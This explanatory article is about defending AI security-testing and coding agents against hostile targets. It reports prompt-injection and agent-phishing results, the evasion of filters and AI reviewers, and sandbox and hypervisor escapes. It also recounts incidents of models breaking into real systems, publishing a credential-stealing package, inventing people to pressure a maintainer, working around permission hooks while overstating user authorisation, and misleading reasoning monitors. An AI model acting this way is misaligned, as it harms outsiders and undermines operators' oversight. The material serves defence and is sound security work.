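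The attacker's first email worked 61.4% of the time, so the choice of trick mattered at least as much as persistence. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email thread. In one example, Sonnet flagged the original email as a prompt injection but treated the forged message as something the user had "explicitly stated". Without further changes, the best emails also worked in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

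The set-up favoured the attacker, who knew the assistant's standing instructions. Those instructions were to act without asking whenever it considered an action appropriate. The harm was only an unwanted reply, and a model might be more careful about running a program. Still, a score below 1% on fixed attacks was clearly a poor guide to how the same model would handle revised ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

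### Resisting instructions and resisting bait

Researchers have tested Opus 4.8 against both injection attacks and agent phishing. Injection attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time in the Gray Swan test and 2.09% of the time in coding, but the model ran the booby-trapped program in all 30 agent-phishing runs.

Injection tests and the agent-phishing experiment measure different abilities. An agent fails an injection test when it abandons the user's task for somebody else's. In agent-phishing, the agent keeps working on the user's task but misjudges a file. The experiment predates Opus 5, which may do better, but its injection scores are not a reason to assume so.

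In an update to *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE*, veganmosfet (2026) got Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to run untrusted code with approvals switched off, after asking them only to summarise a small project.

Training a model to resist injection can make it more vulnerable to some attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version of the same model that other researchers had trained to resist injection. When an email tried to get a reply by falsely claiming permission, Llama replied 54.0% of the time and SecAlign 88.2%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training had taught SecAlign to resist familiar attack wording, which these emails didn't contain.

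In another test, the researchers also asked both models to report suspicious emails. Both ignored every planted instruction, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the attacks and SecAlign only 54.6%. An agent that sorts security alerts would be less useful if it silently ignored attacks. The test covered one training method on one fairly old model, so other methods may not have the same effect.

### CAI's four layers

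After their attacks on CAI, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning gave it four layers of protection.

1. A container separates the agent's commands from the host.
2. A filter checks web pages for known injection patterns before the model reads them. If it finds one, it returns an error instead of the page. It labels all other outside content as data.
3. A check on new files blocks scripts that would decode hidden text and run it.
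4. Further checks use patterns and a language model to look for subtler attacks in what the agent reads. They also block outgoing web requests that would send the result of a hidden command, such as a list of the operator's keys.

With the guardrails on, none of the 140 attempts succeeded, compared with 128 without them. They added 12.3 milliseconds on average and used about 47 megabytes of memory. Language models usually take much longer than 12 milliseconds to answer, so simple pattern checks probably blocked most of the attempts.

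Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tested the guardrails on the same 14 attack variants that they had built them to stop. One rule looks for a phrase that appears in their own attack pages, which another attacker would have no reason to use. The ten repetitions of each attack also add little information about new attacks, so the sample is closer to 14 than to 140. Even if the 14 were a random selection of all possible attacks, blocking every one would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19% on new ones:

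1 − 0.05^(1/14) ≈ 0.19

At that failure rate, a filter would still block 14 random attacks in a row one time in 20. The true rate could be higher, because the filter's designers had already seen these 14.

The paper also claims that the guardrails wrongly block fewer than one in 1,000 harmless inputs, but it describes no test on harmless pages. Such a test would matter for a security agent because genuine vulnerability reports often contain encoded commands. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning call the protection fragile. All 14 variants had beaten an earlier set of CAI guardrails, and the researchers expect each new model capability to create possible ways around the current set.

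Pasquini and colleagues switched on CAI's guardrails for their 2026 audit and still took over its worker. Their bait contained no planted instruction for the filters to find, and the guardrails in the audited tools checked only proposed commands, not what the worker did.

### Filters against a persistent attacker

Anthropic tested commercial filters against an attacker that adapts, so their results are better than those of CAI's filters in that respect. In a browser test from the time of Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

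| Model | Model alone | Older safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards cut successful attacks by 80–86%, while the older ones had hardly helped Opus 4.5. These percentages are for individual attacks, but an attacker who keeps trying needs only one success. In the later Opus 4.6 figures, safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a fall of about a quarter. The two tests differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that filters are much better at stopping a single attack than repeated attempts.

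Some attacks can't be recognised from their text, however good the filter is. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, while the other just said that a reply would be fine. They ran all 8,400 emails through Meta's Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, which scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A poor result was likely because the filters read only the email, which doesn't show what the user allowed. Filters in security agents have the same problem when they read a target's web page without access to the agreed scope of the test.

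Model providers also filter how operators use their models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that its cybersecurity classifiers will continue to block some benign uses, to leave a wider safety margin. These classifiers protect the public from misuse of the model. They weren't designed to protect a tester from a hostile server, and they may interrupt legitimate tests.

### Approval by a second AI system

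Claude Code's auto-mode and Codex's auto-review leave most approvals to a second AI system. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that injection attacks against Opus 5 succeed about 0% of the time when it runs with both injection detectors and auto-mode.

This claim covers the whole combination, so it doesn't show what auto-mode adds. It is also limited to prompt injection. Friendly Fire used a misleading program and ordinary-looking documentation to get past both companies' automatic approval, though the models were older than Opus 5.

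A second reviewer helps most if it makes different mistakes from the agent. If each wrongly accepts 10% of harmful programs, both will accept 1% of them if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they are always fooled by the same programs. A reviewer that reads the same fake source code as the agent is likely to reach the same conclusion. Developers can keep the target's text away from the reviewer, but the reviewer then has less information for judging what an unfamiliar program does.

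The agent must also be unable to bypass or turn off the approval system. The commentary on the September system card reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around permission hooks (programs that check an action before the agent takes it) when the hooks were broken, and sometimes overstated what the user had authorised in doing so. In fewer than 0.01% of cases, it started helper agents with the permission checks turned off. It was trying to finish its task, and nobody was attacking it at the time.

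### Approval by people

The agent-phishing runs had no human approval, so they don't measure how often a person would have stopped the attack. There is little direct evidence about people who approve agents' commands, but studies of other warnings are discouraging. People pay less attention to a browser's security warnings after seeing many of them, and hospital staff respond less reliably to alarms that are usually false.

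Approving an agent's commands creates similar conditions. The agents in the agent-phishing experiment had up to 70 turns per target. If each turn needed approval, testing 500 targets could produce 35,000 requests, which would take a reviewer about 97 hours at ten seconds each. If one target in 10,000 were hostile, a reviewer could see up to 700,000 requests for every hostile target, and would probably read the later ones less carefully.

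Even an alert reviewer might see nothing wrong. In the password vault attack, the reviewer would see only a request to run a documented decryption program with a password the agent had found, which is reasonable for a tester to do. The program's output would also look normal afterwards.

Human approval should work better against cruder attacks. The command that CAI decoded from the hostile web page would have opened a connection from the operator's machine to the target. An experienced tester would recognise and refuse such a command.

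Reviewers could also check whether a program came from the target. The session record usually shows this, while the program's safety may be very hard to judge. An operator could let the agent use its standard tools freely and require approval only before it runs a program or script from the target. Reviewers would then get far fewer requests and could see the risk without finding the hidden flaw. This would help less in code review, where every file comes from outside. The rule would also have to cover scripts the agent writes using code copied from the target.

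### Will agents always be vulnerable?

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian offer an argument for why, based on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what it contains and under what conditions it is allowed. They apply the theory to an agent's actions. Paying a travel refund, for example, is appropriate if the head of department has approved it. An email may claim that the refund was approved, but labelling the email "data" rather than "instructions" doesn't establish whether the claim is true.

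Their argument has four premises.

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts about the world, such as whether somebody really gave permission.
2. The agent can verify only some of these facts.
3. For some action, there are two possible situations that look identical to the agent. In one the action is appropriate. In the other it isn't, and an attacker has produced the same appearance without contradicting anything the agent has verified.
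4. The agent's decision can depend only on what it observes.

It follows that the agent must act with the same probability in both situations. Call the appropriate situation w⁺, the attack w⁻ and the action a. O(w) is everything the agent observes in situation w, and π is the probability that it acts:

π(O(w⁻), a) + [1 − π(O(w⁺), a)] = 1

Because the agent observes the same thing in both cases, if it carries out the attack with probability p, it blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to one, so at least one of the two errors happens half the time or more. An agent that never falls for the attack always blocks the legitimate action.

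The proof is sound, but the title's "always" depends on premise 3, which the proof doesn't establish. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this, and argue only that such pairs of situations will become common as agents work more independently. They point out that attackers can invent endless contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them.

The best response is to add verification where the agent can't tell two situations apart. If a trusted checker identifies the situation for the agent, the theorem no longer applies. This is often practical for claims about permission. Santos-Grueiro's malware-analysis system checked each proposed action against what the analyst had authorised. A message forged to look like it came from the user would fail the same check.

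Clearer instructions also remove some of the ambiguity. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents email threads that combined an authorised request with an unauthorised one to write to an outsider. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised request in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. A tester's operator can also state what is out of scope instead of expecting the agent to infer it. But these threads contained no deliberate deception, so the results don't show that such a rule would withstand an attacker.

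Verification is harder for bait, because the agent needs to know whether a program is safe, and no method can decide that for every program. Pasquini and colleagues doubt that anyone can eliminate such manipulation, because testing agents need high privileges and a very wide range of actions. A restriction strict enough to prevent all abuse would also prevent useful work.

But the theorem assumes that the agent can only act or refuse, and that acting is harmful in one of the two situations. An operator can greatly reduce that harm by having the agent run the target's program on a machine with no secrets and no route to the host. The agent can still use the program if it turns out to be genuine. The title of *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) expresses the same view.

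## How can the system be built so that a hijacked agent does little harm?

Pasquini and colleagues end their audit of testing tools by proposing a safer design. They assume that a determined attacker will eventually run code on the worker, so they treat the worker as hostile from the start and limit what it can reach. They still see value in defences against manipulation, but don't want the operator's safety to depend on them.

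### The separated design

The worker runs in a sandbox without access to the host's network or to Docker's controls, and it holds no secrets for an attacker to steal. The researchers advise treating everything on it as public. If a tool needs a key, for example to query a paid search service, the orchestrator sends the request and returns only the answer. Some of the audited tools instead put sensitive folders in their containers. DarkMoon's container includes the operator's settings folder for Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines. CAI's orchestrator container includes the folder where people usually keep their keys for logging in to other computers.

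The orchestrator runs in its own container on a separate network, which stops the attacker from moving from the worker to the keys and the agent's memory. Pasquini and colleagues found no strong reason to run the orchestrator in a container rather than directly on the host, but the container adds a layer of protection if something else fails. The operator's control panel also requires a login secret that the worker never receives.

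Some text still crosses this boundary, because the orchestrator reads the output of the worker's commands, and the attacker can choose that output. If the orchestrator's code pastes the output into a command or a database query, the attacker may be able to run code on the orchestrator's side of the boundary. Developers know how to prevent this fault, and they have less code to check when all commands and results travel through one channel.

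The operator also needs a channel for files such as reports and evidence. It is safer to avoid shared folders, which gave attackers a way into several audited tools. Instead, the model requests one file by name, and the orchestrator copies it into an isolated folder. Every file passes through this step, so the operator can scan it or require approval there. The same check can cover any new skill or plug-in that the agent writes. Checking these blocks the persistence stage of the attack, except for text planted in the agent's memory.

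The orchestrator should run as few tools for the model as possible. AIRecon's Python tool, which ran on the host, shows the danger, but simpler tools can be dangerous too. For example, if a tool saves reports under file names that the model chooses and doesn't check those names, a manipulated model could supply one that points outside the reports folder and overwrites a start-up file. Moving such tools to the worker prevents this kind of escape from the sandbox.

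An egress proxy outside the worker controls which addresses the worker may contact. The orchestrator stores the list of allowed addresses, and only the user can change it. Unlike the guardrails in the audited tools, the proxy checks the traffic itself, whichever program sent it. This limits attacks launched from the operator's machine against outsiders. Pasquini and colleagues see little benefit in also restricting commands or files on the worker, because the operator can discard the worker.

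In the proposed design, tools with special permissions get their own containers. Nmap needs low-level network access that most testing tools don't, so it runs in a "privileged worker" where the model can't run code of its own. The model can only request common kinds of scan through a small interface, which leaves out Nmap's option to run custom scripts. An attacker who takes over the ordinary worker therefore doesn't get the permissions that make a sandbox escape easier.

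This last rule needs more work. Nmap reads replies from the target, so a flaw in Nmap could still give a hostile target control of the privileged container. Low-level scans also send packets that an ordinary web proxy can't forward. The paper describes sending the scanner's traffic through the same gateway but doesn't explain how. The gateway would need a firewall that filters individual packets.

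### One hijack in three deployments

Suppose a freelance bug hunter's agent tests a company's web shop and runs a booby-trapped program it found there. The bug hunter has API keys, a login for the bug bounty platform and unpublished reports about other companies. The table compares three ways of running the agent. In the middle one, the container holds the API keys and can send commands to Docker on the host, as in some of the audited tools.

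| What the attacker gets | Laptop, no sandbox | Container with broad privileges | Separated design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files from this job | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| API keys | Yes | Yes | No |
| Platform login and other clients' reports | Yes | Yes, after one more step | No |
| Control of the host | Immediately | After one more step | Only through a flaw in the sandbox or a channel |
| Access after the operator deletes the worker | Yes | Yes, from the host | Only if planted text survives in the agent's memory |
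| Systems the attacker can attack from here | Any | Any | Those on the gateway's list |

On the laptop, the attacker's program runs under the bug hunter's own account, so the attacker has almost nothing left to do. The container delays the attacker by about one command. A buyer who reads "runs in Docker" in a tool's description might expect protection close to that in the last column, but this container set-up is much closer to the first.

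Even in the separated design, the attacker gets the files from the current job. If a job covers 50 of a client's servers and an intruder controls one of them, the worker may hold findings about the other 49. Wiping the worker after the job is too late to protect those findings. The operator can reduce this risk by starting a new worker for each server, but the agent then has to pass useful findings between workers through the orchestrator.

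Clients also often give testers login accounts, which makes "no secrets" hard to follow literally. For web applications, the gateway can add the password to outgoing requests so that the worker never has it.

### Why the network can't be sealed

An agent has to reach a server to test it, so the target has to be on the gateway's list. If the attacker controls the target, data can always leave the worker through requests to it. An API key of 100 characters fits in a single web request, so limiting traffic volume wouldn't stop the theft. The gateway could search outgoing requests for keys, but the attacker's program can encrypt the keys first. The attacker can also use the same connection to send the program new orders.

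Keeping secrets off the worker matters more than restricting its network, because network rules can't protect a key from the target's owner if the worker can read it. Keeping the key off the worker protects it whichever way data leaves.

Network rules mainly protect everyone else, including the other machines in the operator's home or office. To protect them, the gateway has to check numeric addresses as well as names. A hostile target could point a web name at a file server on the operator's network, much as Baldur pointed one at the visitor's own machine, and a gateway that checked only the name would let the worker connect. The gateway should look up each name itself and refuse private addresses. Doing the lookups at the gateway also prevents a less obvious leak, in which a program hides stolen text in a made-up web name and asks for its address, which sends the text to whoever runs that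 domain.

### Containment failures without a hostile target

In 2026, three organisations that test AI models found that their agents had attacked real systems, even though none of the targets had set a trap for the agents.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models were supposed to break into invented companies on a closed network. The prompt said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. One invented company shared its name with a real website, and in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, an unreleased model couldn't reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into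 one.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for Python software. In the hour or so it was online, 15 real systems installed it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages to check them for malware. The package stole credentials from the scanner, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems. Anthropic doesn't say whether the scanner used AI, but it did the same job as a defensive agent, and the code it was checking could reach valuable credentials. If the scanner had held no credentials, running the package would have done the company much less harm.

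At first, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. In September, it added a fourth case that its first search had missed, and put more of the blame on the models. It now thinks the models were biased towards reading the real internet as a simulation and pursued their task recklessly. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

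The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave its agents open internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to put pressure on its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's virtual machines kept the agents away from its other systems throughout, and no agent tried to break out, but the open internet access meant that an agent could target outsiders without escaping.

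At OpenAI, the agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. In July, they exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to get onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI reports that one agent had also taken full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. When that agent then tried to reach the internet directly, OpenAI's separate network controls stopped it, and it got out only through the package service.

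That case matters for the separated design, because the gateway, the file channel and the scanner's interface are also services that a hostile worker can reach. A flaw in any of them may be as useful to an attacker as a flaw in the sandbox. OpenAI has since moved risky work into virtual machines and put two independent sets of network rules around it. It has also added controls to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits.

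All three organisations were slow to notice. Anthropic found its January case in August. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended. At AISI, a general alarm for unusual traffic went off three days after the first unsanctioned action. An operator can watch the gateway's records, which a program on the worker can't edit. Monitoring the model's reasoning is less dependable. Anthropic tried new monitors that read this reasoning on records of past tests, and they missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated.

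These agents ran without the safeguards that the companies put on their public products, and some of their tasks were impossible or misconfigured, so operators can expect such behaviour less often. But newer models still behave this way. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%.

Impossible tasks also seem to make agents probe their restrictions. In OpenAI's exercise, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the package service. An operator who restricts network access may unintentionally make some jobs impossible, so the agent should have a way to report that it is blocked and stop.

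Anthropic now asks its testing partners to check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is no internet. If someone has left a connection open, the instruction is still clear, but the statement is false and may lead the model to doubt that the systems it finds are real.

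### Container, virtual machine or separate computer?

A container is the lightest of the three, but its safety depends heavily on its settings. OSV's *CVE-2026-27002*, an entry in a database of open-source flaws, describes how an attacker could change the container settings of the AI assistant OpenClaw, which could give a container access to the host's folders or network. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw by making the software reject such settings.

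Another flaw in 2026 affected Docker's command for copying files between a container and the host. *CopyEscape*, by ronmasas, one of the people who found the flaw, explains that a malicious container could use the copy to create or overwrite files on the operator's machine. The CyberSec Guru's *CVE-2026-17106* distinguishes this from a conventional escape, in which a program in the container directly accesses the host's kernel or files. The flaw may be more serious for the separated design than that distinction suggests, because the orchestrator has to copy files out of the worker, and a developer might well have used this command to do it. Docker has fixed the flaw. A safer channel would transfer only the file's contents and save them under a name that the orchestrator picks.

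Some coding agents run individual commands in a lighter sandbox on the user's own machine. The AI Now Institute points to two flaws reported in 2026 in Claude Code's sandbox. It argues that an attacker who can run code inside a sandbox can identify its type and then choose an escape method that suits it.

Because a virtual machine has its own kernel, the attacker has to find a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, or in something the operator has shared with the machine. Researchers found several in 2026:

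- Januscape affected KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) warned that someone with administrator rights in a virtual machine could run commands on the host. A working demonstration was public by 8 July, but the university knew of no real attacks.
- Zapscape also affected KVM, according to the security vendor GajShield, but only where the host allowed virtual machines to run further virtual machines inside them.
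- Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes an escape from UTM, a program for running Windows or Linux on a Mac. The researchers found it by giving Claude a handful of prompts.
- Docker Sandboxes, a product for isolating agents, left some shared folders writable even when the operator had made them read-only, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026).

The design's ban on shared folders would have made the Docker Sandboxes flaw harmless. Pasquini and colleagues consider it mostly irrelevant whether the agent's commands run with administrator rights on the worker, but an attacker needed those rights to exploit either of the two KVM flaws. If the worker is a virtual machine, running ordinary tools from an account without administrator rights is therefore a small change to the design that gives the attacker one more obstacle.

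These flaws don't show that virtual machines are as weak as containers. The container escapes in the audit relied on settings that developers had chosen, whereas the KVM and UTM escapes all depended on software faults that an update can fix. But the UTM case suggests that AI is making such faults easier to find, so operators who use virtual machines need to install updates quickly.

A separate computer isolates the agent further, because an attacker who takes full control of it still has to cross a network to reach the operator's main machine. It can be a cheap spare laptop or a server rented for one job. A rented server is usually a virtual machine too, but an attacker who escapes from it reaches the provider's hardware, away from the operator's files. A rented server is also easy to delete, while a physical machine needs a fresh installation after each job. Either way, the computer must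 hold no credentials for the operator's other systems, including those that cloud providers can attach to a rented server.

For an agent that visits many strangers' servers, running the worker in a container on a rented machine seems sensible. The next best choice is a virtual machine on the operator's computer. A container directly on that computer is reasonable only if it has minimal permissions and updates are installed promptly.

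### What the separation costs

Pasquini and colleagues accept that their design adds complexity, but they don't measure the overhead. Virtual machines take more memory than containers and usually start more slowly, which adds up if each target gets a new one. The delay may be small compared with the time the model takes to generate its responses, particularly if the operator prepares machines in advance.

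Losing some of the tools' functions may be a bigger problem. The narrow interface leaves out Nmap's custom scripts, which testers use to check for particular weaknesses. Some of these scripts can run on the ordinary worker, but those that need low-level access can't. Many tests also depend on the target connecting back to the tester. To find certain hidden flaws, for instance, a tester makes the target contact an outside server and watches for the connection. The gateway would have to allow traffic to that server, which would give an attacker another place to send data.

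This setup needs upkeep after installation. Each scanner with special permissions needs its own container and interface, which someone has to update when the scanner changes, and the allowed addresses change with every job. Most users probably never build even PentAGI's optional two-server arrangement. For a freelancer, the easiest large improvement is likely to be a disposable machine with no personal accounts on it, and the separate scanner can come later.

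### Code review and alert handling

An agent that reviews code doesn't need to connect to a live target, so the operator can cut off the network access that a penetration test requires. The operator can download any libraries the code needs in advance, then run the review on a disposable worker with no internet access. A program like the one in Friendly Fire could still run there, but it couldn't contact the attacker. If the worker instead fetches libraries from an internal package service during the review, that service becomes part of the boundary isolating the worker, as it did at OpenAI.

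Coding agents that run everything under one user account are hard to split into orchestrator and worker. The operator can instead put the whole agent in a disposable virtual machine and keep the model key outside it. A gateway adds the key to each request on its way to the model's provider. Anthropic asks for much the same arrangement in its partners' hacking tests, with the model's API as the only outside connection. The gateway should also replace any other key in a request. Otherwise, an attacker could use their own key to send stolen code to their own account with the same provider.

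The AI Now Institute doesn't consider sandboxing sufficient. It advises keeping untrusted material away from agents that can run arbitrary code, which would rule out the separated design. But Friendly Fire didn't include a sandbox escape, so it doesn't show that a well-isolated reviewer is unsafe. Reviewing an ordinary library on a disposable machine with no secrets and no internet access seems an acceptable risk, similar to the one analysts already take when they run malware to study it.

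The institute also warns against using an agent's output for safety-critical decisions or passing it to an automated system that doesn't clean it. This applies however strong the sandbox is, because the agent's normal report leaves the sandbox and can contain a false verdict that a library is safe or a suggested repair with a hidden flaw. A person or an independent test should therefore check the agent's changes before they enter the product.

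The "no secrets" rule is hard to apply to an agent that sorts alerts, because logs contain usernames, internal addresses and sometimes customers' data. The operator should concentrate instead on limiting the agent's network access. The agent rarely needs to contact outside addresses, so the operator can block all connections except those to the model. The program that displays the agent's reports shouldn't load images or open links automatically, since a link can carry data to an attacker.

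If the agent also responds to attacks, it can use a narrow interface like the one for Nmap. A separate program would hold the administrator's rights and accept only a few requests, such as isolating a computer or suspending an account. An attacker who misled the agent then couldn't get it to install software, but might still get it to lock out the staff investigating the attack. Some of these requests therefore need a limit or a person's approval.

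### What the design leaves open

An attacker confined to the worker can still plant lasting text in the agent's memory, because the orchestrator saves lessons from the worker's reports. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that a person approve new skills and that jobs share as little memory as possible. The operator could keep a separate memory for each client, so that a hostile server at one company can't influence tests at another. The agent would then have to relearn general lessons for each client, and a planted memory could still affect later tests for the same client.

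An attack can also escape the sandbox through the agent's reports. An attacker with access to the worker can alter a script that supposedly demonstrates a vulnerability, and the operator may run it on the host to check the finding. The operator can inspect the script when it arrives through the file channel, but a booby-trapped program can look harmless, as in the password vault example. It is safer to read reports as plain text and run demonstrations on another disposable machine. A bug hunter who forwards the script to the company's security team may put that team at risk too.

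The attacker can also keep using the worker until the operator deletes it. The gateway limits the damage to systems on its list, but the list may include a client's other servers. Attacks on those servers from the tester's address would look like part of the agreed test. A time limit on each worker and an alarm for traffic that doesn't match any command from the orchestrator both help.

Nobody appears to have tested the full design. Pasquini and colleagues describe it but don't report building or attacking it. STRIX, the closest tool in their audit, has no outside gateway to restrict its worker's traffic.

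Anthropic's review of its own recent tests offers some indirect evidence. In tests run inside its sandbox software, the company found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems. It did find that models had used several configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a break-in elsewhere.
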